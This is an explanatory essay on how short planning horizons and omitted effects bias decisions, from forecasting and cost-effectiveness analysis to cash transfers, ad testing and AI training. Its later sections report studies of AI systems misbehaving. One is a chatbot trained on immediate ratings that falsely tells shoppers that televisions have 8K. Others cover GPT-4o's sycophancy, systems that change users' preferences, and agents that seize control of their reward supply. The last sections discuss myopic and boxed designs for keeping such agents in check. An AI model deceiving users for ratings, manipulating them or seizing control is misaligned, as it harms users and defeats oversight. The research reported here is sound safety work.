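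Part of the increase arises because more borders change in 25 years than in five, which makes a low score harder to achieve. Somebody who knew in advance that the answer to 9 of the 40 border questions would be yes, and gave all 40 a 22.5% chance, would have scored 0.17 at 25 years. The forecasters did slightly better without knowing the total, so their forecasts contained some information about individual borders even 25 years ahead.

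Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most for forecasts 25 years ahead. At that range, a simple average also did slightly better than a method designed to combine different pieces of information, though that method did better at 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that disagreements between long-range forecasts may be mostly noise. If so, a donor could reduce the noise by averaging independent estimates before deciding to leave distant effects out.

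The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and most gave their answers quickly. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they acknowledge that the period was fairly calm. In 1997 they also asked about the risk of nuclear war over the next century. Proliferation specialists put it at 40% on average and the others at 42%, but nobody can fully check those forecasts until 2097.

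Older predictions help little because many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, adds that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if a government stops collecting the relevant figures.

Making a decision also requires forecasting how an action would change events. A government might know that Pakistan is likely to test a nuclear weapon without knowing how much a trade agreement would change that likelihood. Even after 25 years, it can observe only what happened under the policy it chose. Tetlock and colleagues' results show that people can predict some distant events, but not that they can predict how an action will change those events.

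### Errors that all favour the early option

Even when a shorter horizon reduces the average loss, the remaining errors may all favour the same kind of option. Suppose that in half of a planner's choices, an option with early rewards is better by 10, and in the other half, an option with later rewards is better by 2. A planner with a short horizon leaves out the later rewards, so it always picks the early option. It loses nothing in the first half of the choices and 2 in each of the others, an average loss of 1.

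A long-horizon planner counts everything, but its estimates of the difference have errors with a standard deviation of 12. It rejects the early option about 20% of the time when that option is better, and the late option about 43% of the time when that one is better. Its average loss is about 1.4, so the short-horizon planner does better overall. But the short-horizon planner's mistakes all favour early rewards, while the long-horizon planner errs in both directions. More data would make the long-horizon planner's mistakes rarer, but the short-horizon planner would keep rejecting every late option until someone extended its horizon.

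## When the omitted effects lean one way

When a comparison of two options leaves out some effects, it is wrong by the difference between the two options' omitted effects. Over many comparisons, these errors may be random, favouring each kind of option about equally, and so tend to average out. They are systematic if, on average, they favour a recognisable kind of option, such as projects whose costs come late.

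Suppose a city council approves 100 projects, each with a counted benefit of 2. The omitted effects of each project are independent of the others and have a standard deviation of 10. If they average zero, the expected total benefit is 200, and there is a 98% chance that the projects together do more good than harm. If they average −3, the expected total is a loss of 100, and the chance falls to 16%. With 10,000 projects, the total will almost certainly be positive if the omitted effects average zero and negative if they average −3.

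If each of the council's options has omitted effects averaging −3, the council can still choose correctly among them, because every total falls by the same expected amount. The choice goes wrong when one option is to do nothing, or to fund projects whose omitted effects are better.

### Prevention and depletion

A prevention project, such as strengthening a dam, costs 100 now and returns 10 a year for 20 years. A depletion project, such as felling a forest that protects farmland from erosion, yields 50 now and costs 5 a year for 20 years. Without discounting, their scores depend on the horizon as follows.

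| Horizon | Prevention | Depletion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −50 | +25 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0 |
| 20 years | +100 | −50 |

A planner with a five-year horizon fells the forest and neglects the dam, while one who counts all 20 years does the opposite. Any horizon shorter than ten years leads to the wrong decision on both projects.

Ordinary discounting doesn't explain the five-year planner's choice. At NICE's rate of 3.5% a year, the dam is worth 42 and felling the forest is worth −21. The planner would need a discount rate above about 7.7% to prefer felling. The five-year cutoff gives the same scores as a discount rate of about 19%, which few people would defend if someone proposed it openly.

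If the planner receives 20 offers of each kind, she accepts every depletion project and rejects every prevention project. She expects to gain 500 but loses 1,000, and she also gives up the 2,000 that the dams would have returned.

She may never discover the mistake from her comparisons. Suppose she starts one depletion project every year. Her income exceeds her costs for ten years, but from the 21st year she loses 50 a year. Even then, starting another project scores +25, because she has to pay the costs of the earlier projects whatever she does now, so they cancel out of the comparison. Stopping would cost her 50 immediately and save only 25 within her horizon. She would have to look at her accounts or the farmland to see that something was wrong.

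### Choices that cannot be undone

The forest planner knew what losses felling would cause but didn't count them. Someone who doesn't know the later losses may be able to wait and find out, unless she has already made an irreversible choice.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to irreversibly develop a wilderness when its future value to people is uncertain. They showed that preservation is worth more to someone who expects to learn that value than to someone who ignores the chance of learning it. Ignoring that chance therefore favours development.

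For example, developing a valley brings in 50 in each of two decades. Preserving it is worth 40 in the first decade and, with equal probability, either 100 or nothing in the second. A planner who compares averages values development at 100 in total. She values preserving the valley for both decades at 40 + 50 = 90, and preserving it now and developing it later also comes to 90. She therefore develops it at once.

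But if she will know after ten years what the wilderness is worth, she can preserve it for now, keep it if it turns out to be worth 100, and develop it otherwise. This plan is worth

40 + ½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = 115

which is 15 more than developing at once. If learning isn't guaranteed, waiting is still better as long as the chance of learning in time is above 40%.

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning, given that the valley is preserved, from the net value of preserving it when learning is possible. In the example, the value of learning, called quasi-option value, is 115 − 90 = 25, and the net value of preserving is 115 − 100 = 15. A planner who added 25 to the 115 would count the value of learning twice, because the 115 already includes it.

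Free information can't make a sensible planner worse off in expectation, because she can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. It can help her only if she has taken an option that still leaves her a choice, so leaving out the value of learning can only make that option look worse.

Sometimes that option is to act rather than wait. If a species will die out unless somebody creates a reserve this year, creating the reserve keeps more choices open. Sometimes people can learn only by starting, as when a mining company has to dig a small pit to find out how much ore there is. Counting the value of learning would then favour digging the pit.

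### Treatments that pay off late

Many medical treatments resemble the dam, with a cost now and benefits spread over years. Suppose a drug costs £20,000 once and gives the patient an extra tenth of a year of healthy life in each of the next 20 years. It costs £40,000 per healthy year if we count only the first five years of benefits, but £10,000 if we count all 20. (With discounting at 3.5%, the figures are about £44,000 and £14,000.) At either of the values NICE asks analysts to use, £25,000 and £35,000 per healthy year, the drug is too expensive over five years but acceptable over 20.

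Ending the analysis after five years assumes that patients would do equally well from then on with or without the drug. NICE's rule that the time horizon must cover every important difference is meant to prevent this. The rule has the same wording in an earlier NICE guide, *The reference case*.

A review of American studies suggests that short horizons tend to make treatments look like worse value. *The influence of time horizon on results of cost-effectiveness analyses* (2017) covers 782 analyses from 2005 to 2014, all done from the point of view of whoever pays for the treatment. A quarter of them used a horizon of five years or less. Among those that reported results for several horizons, a longer horizon made the treatment look like better value in 19 cases and worse value in four. If each direction were equally likely, 19 or more of the 23 cases would show better value about once in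 770 times.

The analysts found the difference by running one calculation with several horizons, which takes little work and which more people could do. However, those who report several horizons may do so because they already expect the horizon to matter, so the 23 cases may not be typical. *The influence of time horizon on results of cost effectiveness analyses* also counts changes in the cost of a unit of health, which don't always reverse a decision. For example, a fall from £15,000 to £10,000 would not change the decision at NICE's working values.

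A longer horizon also requires more guesswork. *Time Horizon Bias in Economic Evaluations* models two hypothetical treatments with five years of trial data and horizons of up to 50 years, so the model relies on assumptions for as many as 45 years. The researchers tried optimistic, intermediate and conservative assumptions about whether the survival benefit would continue.

Assumptions about how long a benefit lasts can replace one systematic error with another. If the benefit of the £20,000 drug stops after year five, the drug costs £40,000 per healthy year, however far the analysis extends beyond that. An analyst who assumes that the benefit lasts 20 years will make the drug look four times as cost-effective as it is. The company selling the drug has an incentive to encourage that assumption, so a rule favouring long horizons needs to come with scrutiny of the effects assumed for later years.

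### Supply chains, where every omission adds to the total

Counting effects over a longer period can make a treatment look better or worse, but when analysts trace pollution through a supply chain, nearly everything they leave out makes the total too low.

Life-cycle assessment estimates the environmental effects of making, using and disposing of a product. An analyst studying a steel chair might start with the furniture factory, then add the steelworks that supplied it, then the mine and power station that supplied the steelworks. Each supplier has its own suppliers, so an analyst who works through the processes individually has to stop somewhere and leaves out the rest. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories*, concludes that the missing share varies between products but can be around 50%.

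Economists can estimate the missing part from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. If A is the table of purchases needed for each unit of output, and y is the final purchase, the total production required is

y + Ay + A²y + A³y + …

Each term covers suppliers one stage further back. Industries can't buy negative quantities from each other and rarely emit negative quantities of pollution, so the later terms don't cancel. The main exceptions are credits that some analysts subtract, for instance when recycled material replaces new material.

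Treloar's 1997 study of Australian house building illustrates how fast the terms shrink. Building the houses accounted for 12% of the energy used, immediate suppliers for 41%, their suppliers for 27%, and the next stage for 8%. An analyst who stopped at the immediate suppliers would miss 47% of the energy, and one who went two stages further would still miss 12%.

Nobody observes the true total directly. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018), in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis*, point out that most estimates of the error rely on an artificially constructed complete system. The 50% figure therefore comes from comparing two models, but the direction of the error is much more certain than its size.

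A large error in the totals may not change the ranking of products. Suppose analysts count 60 kilograms of emissions for one chair and 70 for another. If they miss half of each chair's emissions, the true totals are 120 and 140, and the first chair is still cleaner. If they miss half of the first chair's emissions but only 30% of the second's, the true totals are 120 and 100, and the second chair is cleaner. Lenzen found that the missing share depends on the product, so analysts shouldn't assume that it is equal.

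Stopping after a fixed number of stages also favors firms that buy most of their parts. A manufacturer could move some emissions past the cutoff without reducing them by closing its foundry and buying identical castings from a supplier.

Lenzen recommends a hybrid method that uses detailed data for the main processes and input-output tables for the rest. Yang and colleagues objected in 2017 that the tables group different products together, which could cause a larger error than truncation. *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results than process-based LCA* accepts that this is mathematically possible but questions whether it is representative of real economies. A rough industry average seems better than zero for estimating a total, since zero is almost certainly too low. It is less clearly better for comparing two chairs if both get the same average for their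 missing parts, because that average doesn't help the analyst tell which chair's supply chain is dirtier.

### Cash that reaches the neighbours

The effects left out of estimates for charities' programmes could be good or bad. When a village receives cash, people nearby may face higher prices, or they may sell more because their neighbours have money to spend.

GiveWell originally left these effects out of its model of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households in Africa. In 2018 it reviewed five randomised trials, three of which found that people living near recipients ended up consuming substantially less. GiveWell expected the harm from higher prices and the benefit from extra trade to "roughly offset each other", though it called this guess very uncertain. It added a small negative adjustment to its estimate.

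*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied the question in 653 Kenyan villages. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers sorted the villages into local groups and randomly chose whether one-third or two-thirds of the villages in each group would receive cash. This let them compare areas that received a lot of money with areas that received less.

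This design matters because a household in the area lived within two kilometres of seven other villages on average. If money spreads to a nearby village that serves as the comparison group, both villages become richer, and the difference between them leaves out the gain they share, even though the cash caused it.

Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, about the same increase as among recipients. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Each dollar of cash raised local economic activity by an estimated $2.50. Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses could serve more customers without charging much more because they had spare capacity. Non-agricultural businesses averaged just 1.9 customers an hour.

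The margin of error for the $2.50 estimate includes $1, which is roughly what one would expect if neighbours gained nothing. One of the researchers co-founded GiveDirectly, although GiveWell paid for an independent reanalysis that found no major problems.

Taken at face value, the experiment implies that neighbours together gain about 180% as much as recipients. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) cuts this by 40% because the estimate is imprecise and earlier studies were less favourable. It then cuts the result by 20% in Kenya and 25–30% in other countries, because the programme now reaches everybody in a village and often works in more remote places. Finally, it cuts another 20% because the gains go mostly to richer households. This leaves neighbours' combined gains at 68% of recipients' gains in Kenya and about 60% elsewhere.

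GiveWell published the revised estimates in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024). Counting the effects on neighbours raised the programme's estimated value from 1 to between 1.8 and 2, depending on the country. Other changes, including lower child mortality and longer-lasting gains, brought the estimate to 2.6 in Kenya and 3.8 in Malawi. GiveWell kept its list of top charities the same because it estimated that the programmes it was funding were still at least twice as cost-effective as the cash transfers.

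So the omission badly distorted the totals but had little effect on the ranking. In 2021, GiveWell put off reviewing the full Kenyan results because it judged its other grants to be at least five times as cost-effective as cash. That judgement held up, though by a smaller margin than GiveWell might have expected. GiveWell had valued nets in Uganda at 15.5 times its old benchmark. If nothing about the nets had changed, they would now be about 5.5 times as cost-effective as cash in Uganda.

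Adding omitted effects to only one option can also introduce a new bias. Nets raise children's later incomes, and some of that money will presumably reach neighbours too. GiveWell lists consistency across programmes among its uncertainties. Its staff expect health programmes to have weaker effects on neighbours because their income gains are smaller and more spread out, whereas GiveDirectly brings a lot of money to whole villages at about the same time. This is plausible but untested, and a comparison that counts effects on neighbours only for cash will tend to favour cash.

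GiveWell could still be underestimating how long recipients' gains last. It assumes that they shrink by 20% a year after the second year and end after the tenth. Preliminary results from five to seven years after the Kenyan transfers show recipients still spending 12% more, almost as large a gain as in the earlier survey. If gains persist like that, the estimate for Kenya rises from 2.6 to 3.7. GiveDirectly, which has an interest in the findings, says they are still unpublished. GiveWell has given them little weight so far because they haven't been peer reviewed and conflict with most other studies.

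GiveWell has since funded trials of variations on the programme. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) rates them at 4 to 6 times the benchmark, compared with its usual minimum of 6 times for programmes that raise incomes. The case for the grant depends heavily on the chance of expanding whatever works, so GiveWell is counting a benefit of learning that a simpler comparison would leave out.

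### Users who stop looking at ads

In the Kenyan case the ranking survived. In online advertising, the short-term winner can turn out to be the long-term loser.

Companies usually decide how many ads to show by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a page. When they rely on a test of a week or two, they assume that users will keep responding to ads in the same way under both versions. But people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore them.

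Suppose a search engine shows 10% more ads and its revenue immediately rises by 6%. If its users gradually become 8% less likely to click, revenue will end up about 2.5% below where it started. If half of that drop in clicking takes two months to appear, revenue will still be up almost 5% at the end of a two-week test, and the company will keep the extra ads.

Running the test for longer isn't enough, because seasons and changes to the site can shift the immediate effect of the ads by more than users' habits change. To get around this, Google showed both groups the same ads after about three months of different treatment (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015). Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen before.

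This method gives no results until the three months are over. Google therefore added another group that also received the new version but was made up of different randomly chosen users each day. On any given day, these users saw the same ads as the long-exposed group but hadn't had months to get used to them. Comparing the two groups let the researchers track changes in habits while the experiment was still running.

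The experiments showed that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. In 2011, Google changed how it ranked ads to take this into account. It also roughly halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. This is the company's own account, but Google had a strong financial reason to judge accurately whether showing fewer ads would be profitable.

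In a more recent experiment, described in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026), raising the average number of ads from one to about six increased revenue per user by 43%, with a gain at every step. Over the same range, conversions, such as purchases, fell by 5%. Somebody looking only at revenue would choose the most ads. The fall in conversions suggests that users were getting less from the search, but it doesn't establish that the extra revenue would eventually disappear.

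Sahni and Zhang reported in 2024 that users of a search engine were more satisfied with a version that showed more ads. A company that assumed every extra ad did hidden damage could therefore show too few.

### When a short test picks the right option

Even three months can be too short to measure the full effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from technology companies, reports that in a multi-year experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. At YouTube, more varied recommendations increased the number of daily viewers, and the increase grew over a test that lasted more than four months.

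Somebody who stopped the YouTube test early would have underestimated the benefit but still chosen the better version. This seems to be common. Industry contributors to *Evaluating for the long term* broadly agreed that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a long-run outcome than the short-run version of the same outcome. For example, how much people watch in the first few weeks is quite a good predictor of how much they will watch over a year.

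Some of this agreement is automatic, because a long-run outcome that is averaged over the whole experiment includes the first few weeks. The contributors also mostly judged predictors by whether the short and long tests agreed on which version was better, or on whether the difference was statistically significant. A predictor can meet either standard and still misjudge the size of the effect by half. That is accurate enough for choosing between two versions of a page, but not for deciding how much to spend on building one.

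A short test is most likely to pick the wrong version when the early and late effects have different causes. The later benefit of more varied recommendations was a larger version of the early one. Extra ads, however, bring in revenue at once, while the loss of attention builds up afterwards, so a company that measures only early revenue, or trains a learning system to maximise it, will tend to show too many ads.

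## AI systems trained on near-term results

An AI system can end up ignoring later consequences without anyone deciding that it should. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards based on how well they went. A training procedure then changes the program so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Anything that happens after the last reward doesn't affect what the program learns.

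Engineers may choose a discount factor to make training more stable, but how much it reduces the value of a reward a day or a year away depends on how often the program acts. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 24 hours away counts for 99% of its value if a robot acts once a day, but only about half a millionth of its value if the robot acts once a minute.

Training also usually happens in episodes, such as one game, one conversation or one hour in a simulated warehouse. A robot trained in hour-long episodes loses no reward by blocking an aisle with boxes in the 59th minute, because the next episode starts with a tidy warehouse.

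Engineers can lose even more information if they cut recordings into short clips for training. Nidadala and Guthi propose that this is safe if every policy whose clips look the same as the best policy's also earns the same total reward over the whole task. Even when this condition holds, a program that maximises the rewards within each clip can choose badly, as in their example with greedy and patient actions.

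Companies that train chatbots often collect feedback on a chatbot's advice before anyone knows how it turned out. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that people would rate highly. A rater can tell at once whether an answer is polite, but may need weeks to find out whether its advice was good.

### A high rating and a bad purchase

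*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about three models. The chatbot, unlike the shopper, can see a table of the models' features, and none of the models has 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings tells the shopper that two of them do.

The shopper is pleased, gives the conversation a high rating and buys one of the two. When the television arrives, she finds that it doesn't have the resolution she wanted. By then, her rating may already have made the chatbot more likely to give such answers. If it had told the truth, she would have kept her money but might have given it a lower rating.

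Her rating works like the terminal value a planner assigns at its horizon, because it includes her estimate of how the purchase will turn out. But she bases that estimate on what the chatbot told her, so training can raise her rating by teaching the chatbot either to help her choose better or to make her too optimistic.

To measure this effect, Liang and colleagues simulated three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each conversation covered three options, each with a price and eight features. The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the chatbots. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and judged which of two conversations was better. The researchers collected 11,000 of these judgements for each task.

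In one version of the training, the simulated customer judged the conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, the larger model first simulated what happened next, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement, and the customer judged them afterwards. Liang and colleagues call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

They also calculated how much each customer really benefited. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough scores 0.8.

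After training on immediate ratings for the shopping task, Llama-2-7B earned an average rating equivalent to 4.94 out of 5, but the average benefit was −0.71. Since no customer can score below −1, at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight training, the average rating was 3.82 and the average benefit was +0.18, modestly better than buying nothing.

Those results came from a training method that keeps generating new answers and rewarding the best. When the researchers instead trained the model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, immediate feedback gave a benefit of −0.51. Searching harder for high scores made the result worse, as with the horizon effect in chess programs.

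Hindsight training still worked when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, though the benefit fell to +0.12. A poor simulation may wrongly predict that a television will satisfy its buyer, but the chatbot can't cause that error by lying to her, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each person used one version in an imaginary shopping task and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

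| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these chatbots by their ratings at the end of each conversation would have seen almost no difference and might have kept the worse one.

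The damage also spread to other tasks. Training Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings for shopping alone lowered its accuracy at recognising made-up answers to general questions from 57% to 50%. After hindsight training, its accuracy was 58%.

A language model supplied all the feedback used in training. The experiment with people tested only the finished chatbots, so training on real customers' ratings might have a larger or smaller effect. It is also fairly easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution, but it would be much harder to simulate what happens to somebody who takes a chatbot's advice to leave her job. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated chains of events will need other forms of simulation.

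Simulated hindsight also covers only a limited period. A simulation that ends when the television arrives will miss a fault that appears three years later. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping the simulation after N steps shrinks as N grows, by essentially the same formula that limits how much a planner can miss.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

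OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more complicated explanation. The update changed several things, including how the model used memory and recent data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse. It calls this an early assessment, and it does not report training the model again without those ratings to see whether the sycophancy disappeared.

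Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the favourable results from users.

This case is better evidence about approving a model on short-term feedback than about training one on it. OpenAI clearly released a model that users liked in a short trial and then judged it unfit to keep. It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's behaviour, because much else changed at the same time.

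OpenAI also discovered the problem within days by watching how people used the model, so collecting feedback too early cannot be the only reason the feedback failed. A thumbs-up measures whether somebody liked an answer, not whether the answer was good for them. OpenAI responded with a plan to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it may not help with flattery that they continue to enjoy.

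### When the agent plans for less time than its user

An AI agent, which takes a series of actions on a user's behalf, may plan for a shorter period than the user cares about. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* that this mismatch can change how much risk the agent takes when its resources are limited.

In one of their examples, an agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so on average it pays nothing. The agent can't lose more than it has, and the game stops if it runs out of money. The table shows the agent's expected final amount if it plays the remaining rounds as well as possible.

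| First choice | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gold coin | $6.88 | $10 |
| Silver coin | $6.50 | $11 |

With three rounds to play, the agent should take the gold coin, because it can win $10 but lose only $1. With ten rounds, the silver coin is better, because an agent that lost at the start would also miss nine more rounds of winnings. So an agent told to plan for three rounds picks the gold coin even when its user cares about all ten and wants the silver one.

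The mismatch is worse if the user has to pay the agent's debts. When the agent loses $10 but has only $1, somebody may have to cover the other $9. With those debts included, the agent's best three-round plan is worth $1.25 to the user, compared with $4 from taking the silver coin every time.

The limited resource can also be a user's patience. Suppose a chatbot expects to give one more answer, and the user will leave if her satisfaction, now at 10, falls to zero. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 and a 10% chance of subtracting 20. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of subtracting 100. The moderate answer is better on average, adding 7 points compared with 4.5. But if the chatbot can lose only the 10 points of satisfaction that remain, the moderate answer averages 8 and the very detailed answer averages 9, so it gives the very detailed answer.

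Increasing the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing, because the chatbot already ignores any penalty beyond the first 10 points. Developers could add a reward for safer answers. They could also lengthen the horizon, so that losing the user would mean losing more future rewards. But an agent with a long horizon and few resources can become too cautious. In this example, it may keep asking the user vague questions, which always add 1 to her satisfaction, when a moderate answer would be better for her on average.

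Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models. All five chose silver when there were ten rounds. When there were three, the three models designed to reason at length, including OpenAI's o3, chose gold if the researchers let them think for as long as they needed. They chose silver if told to think briefly, as did the two models without extended reasoning.

The researchers present this as an illustration, not as a statistical result. Their instructions didn't make clear who would pay the missing $9. A model that assumed it would owe the money had good reason to choose silver, so that choice doesn't necessarily indicate poor planning.

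### Finishing a long task and looking far ahead

In these examples, the agent plans well up to its horizon. Agents built from language models might instead be greedy, choosing whatever looks best at the next step.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested agents that answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts, which always contained a path to the answer. Some links were traps that scored well immediately but led to worse results later. Greedy agents, which chose the link with the best immediate score, fell into a trap at the first step 56% of the time, compared with 24% for agents that looked a few steps ahead. After their first mistake, the greedy agents recovered 5% of the time, while the agents that looked ahead recovered 22% of the time.

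When Wang and colleagues let the agents keep several promising paths open without looking further along them, the share that chose a trap rose to 72%, because the agents still ranked the paths by their immediate scores.

The researchers' own method, FLARE, is a rolling-horizon planner that simulates up to three steps ahead and scores the whole path. It reduced the share of traps to 18%. On one set of difficult questions, it raised average accuracy across several models from 60% to 72%.

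These results show that greedy choices reduce performance, but not that language models usually make them. Wang and colleagues designed their step-by-step agents to be greedy, and their default model, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024. A model that reasons at length may consider later steps before choosing the next one. In a simulated household, an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% of its tasks, compared with 77.8% for an agent using FLARE and 61.3% for one that used neither method.

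Language models also seem to plan further ahead when their training requires it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's processing of a prompt contains about its later choices. This information faded after the next few tokens (words or parts of words) on text generated from a formal grammar, but it persisted on a task that required longer planning, even in models trained to predict only one token at a time. Training on immediate results therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will consider only the immediate future.

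*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares agents that plan one action at a time with agents that plan a whole task at the start and revise the plan when necessary. On well-defined tasks that involved finding and combining data, planning one action at a time was not consistently more accurate, and it required the models to process much more text. An agent that writes down only its next action may still have considered the whole task when choosing it, so the comparison doesn't show how much weight agents give to later consequences.

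People use "long-horizon" both for agents that can finish long tasks and for agents that consider distant consequences. An agent might spend eight hours rewriting a company's billing software, and its developers might judge it by whether the software passes tests that evening. The agent may complete hundreds of steps correctly and still write code that nobody can update when the tax rules change next year. Another agent may need only ten seconds to advise someone whether to cash in a pension, but the consequences could last for 30 years.

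An agent can also finish a long task by looking only a few steps ahead each time, as FLARE does. Agents trained on longer tasks may learn to avoid early mistakes that would spoil the result, but the training gives them no information about what happens after grading.

### Systems that change what people want

A longer horizon would have helped the television shopper because she wanted 8K resolution before and after her purchase. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change the preferences people use to score them.

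In one example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see any, so the first one scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, so each one after that scores +100. Showing him nothing scores 0. The total score for showing him conspiracy theories is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that looks one step ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that looks three or more steps ahead turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

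By contrast, a clickbait headline gets a click today, but users lose trust in the site and click less later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead shows clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. Google's advertising experiments similarly revealed the later harm from showing poor ads. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

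A longer horizon also gives a system time to influence people in ways that take many steps. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of problems in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the original set after leaving it. They prove that a system with a long enough horizon will change the person's preferences whenever this permanently raises the average reward, however much reward it loses at first. If the change loses 500 points and then adds one point a day, the gain exceeds the loss after 500 days.

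This result concerns what would maximise the reward, and a real system might never discover how to change someone in this way. But the result shows why developers can't rely on a longer horizon to remove the incentive.

Asking people for their ratings later doesn't remove the problem either. Later ratings can expose a false claim about a television, but they may reward a system that has changed what its user wants. If Bob scores every step after he has come to believe in conspiracy theories, even the first one he saw scores +100, so a system that looks only one step ahead would show it to him.

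Developers could use Bob's original preferences throughout, which would protect him from the conspiracy theories. But this could also prevent changes that people have good reason to make. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user initially approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot always follows his original preferences, it may encourage those patterns even when he would otherwise have come to question them.

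Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count, and find that each either permits harmful influence or can make a system too cautious to be useful. One of the strictest allows a system to act only if every possible version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. Under that rule, the system could do nothing in Bob's case. Some researchers have proposed deliberately keeping systems short-sighted to prevent harmful influence, but a system can learn that clickbait works by looking only one step ahead.

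## Limiting an AI system's horizon on purpose

Some researchers want AI systems to have short horizons, because a system that gains nothing from later events has no reason to prepare for them. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents will tend to seek power because more money, more computing power or more control over the people who can switch them off would help with almost any goal. But power usually takes time to acquire and its benefits come later, so a system with a short horizon has less reason to seek it.

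A horizon that is safe for a weak agent may be too long for a stronger one. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step by doing its job. It could instead spend 100 steps earning nothing while it gains control of whatever supplies its reward, and then give itself 50 per step. With a horizon of 102 steps or fewer, it keeps doing its job. But if it becomes skilled enough to take control in 10 steps, only a horizon of 10 steps or fewer removes the incentive to do so.

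One way developers can shorten an agent's horizon is to end the episode at a fixed point, so that the agent counts every reward up to that point and none after it. But an agent at the start of a 1,000-step episode still has plenty of time to take control.

Developers can also discount later rewards heavily, but a large enough reward can still change what the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent that needs 100 steps to gain control keeps doing its job when control yields a reward of 50 per step, but would seek control if the reward were 200 per step.

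The strictest kind of myopic training reinforces each action based only on its immediate reward, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Even a large reward at the next step has no effect on how the action is reinforced.

All these methods change what training rewards. A developer might also hope for a system with no preferences about what happens after its task, but training on short tasks doesn't guarantee that. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that companies might run reinforcement learning over a week or a month at most. He expects this to produce systems that try to get a high score by the end of that period, a very different goal from taking over the world. He added that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and that he knows of no argument that rules this out.

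### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose episodes end before it can affect the outside world. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed, and the episode ends when the operator leaves.

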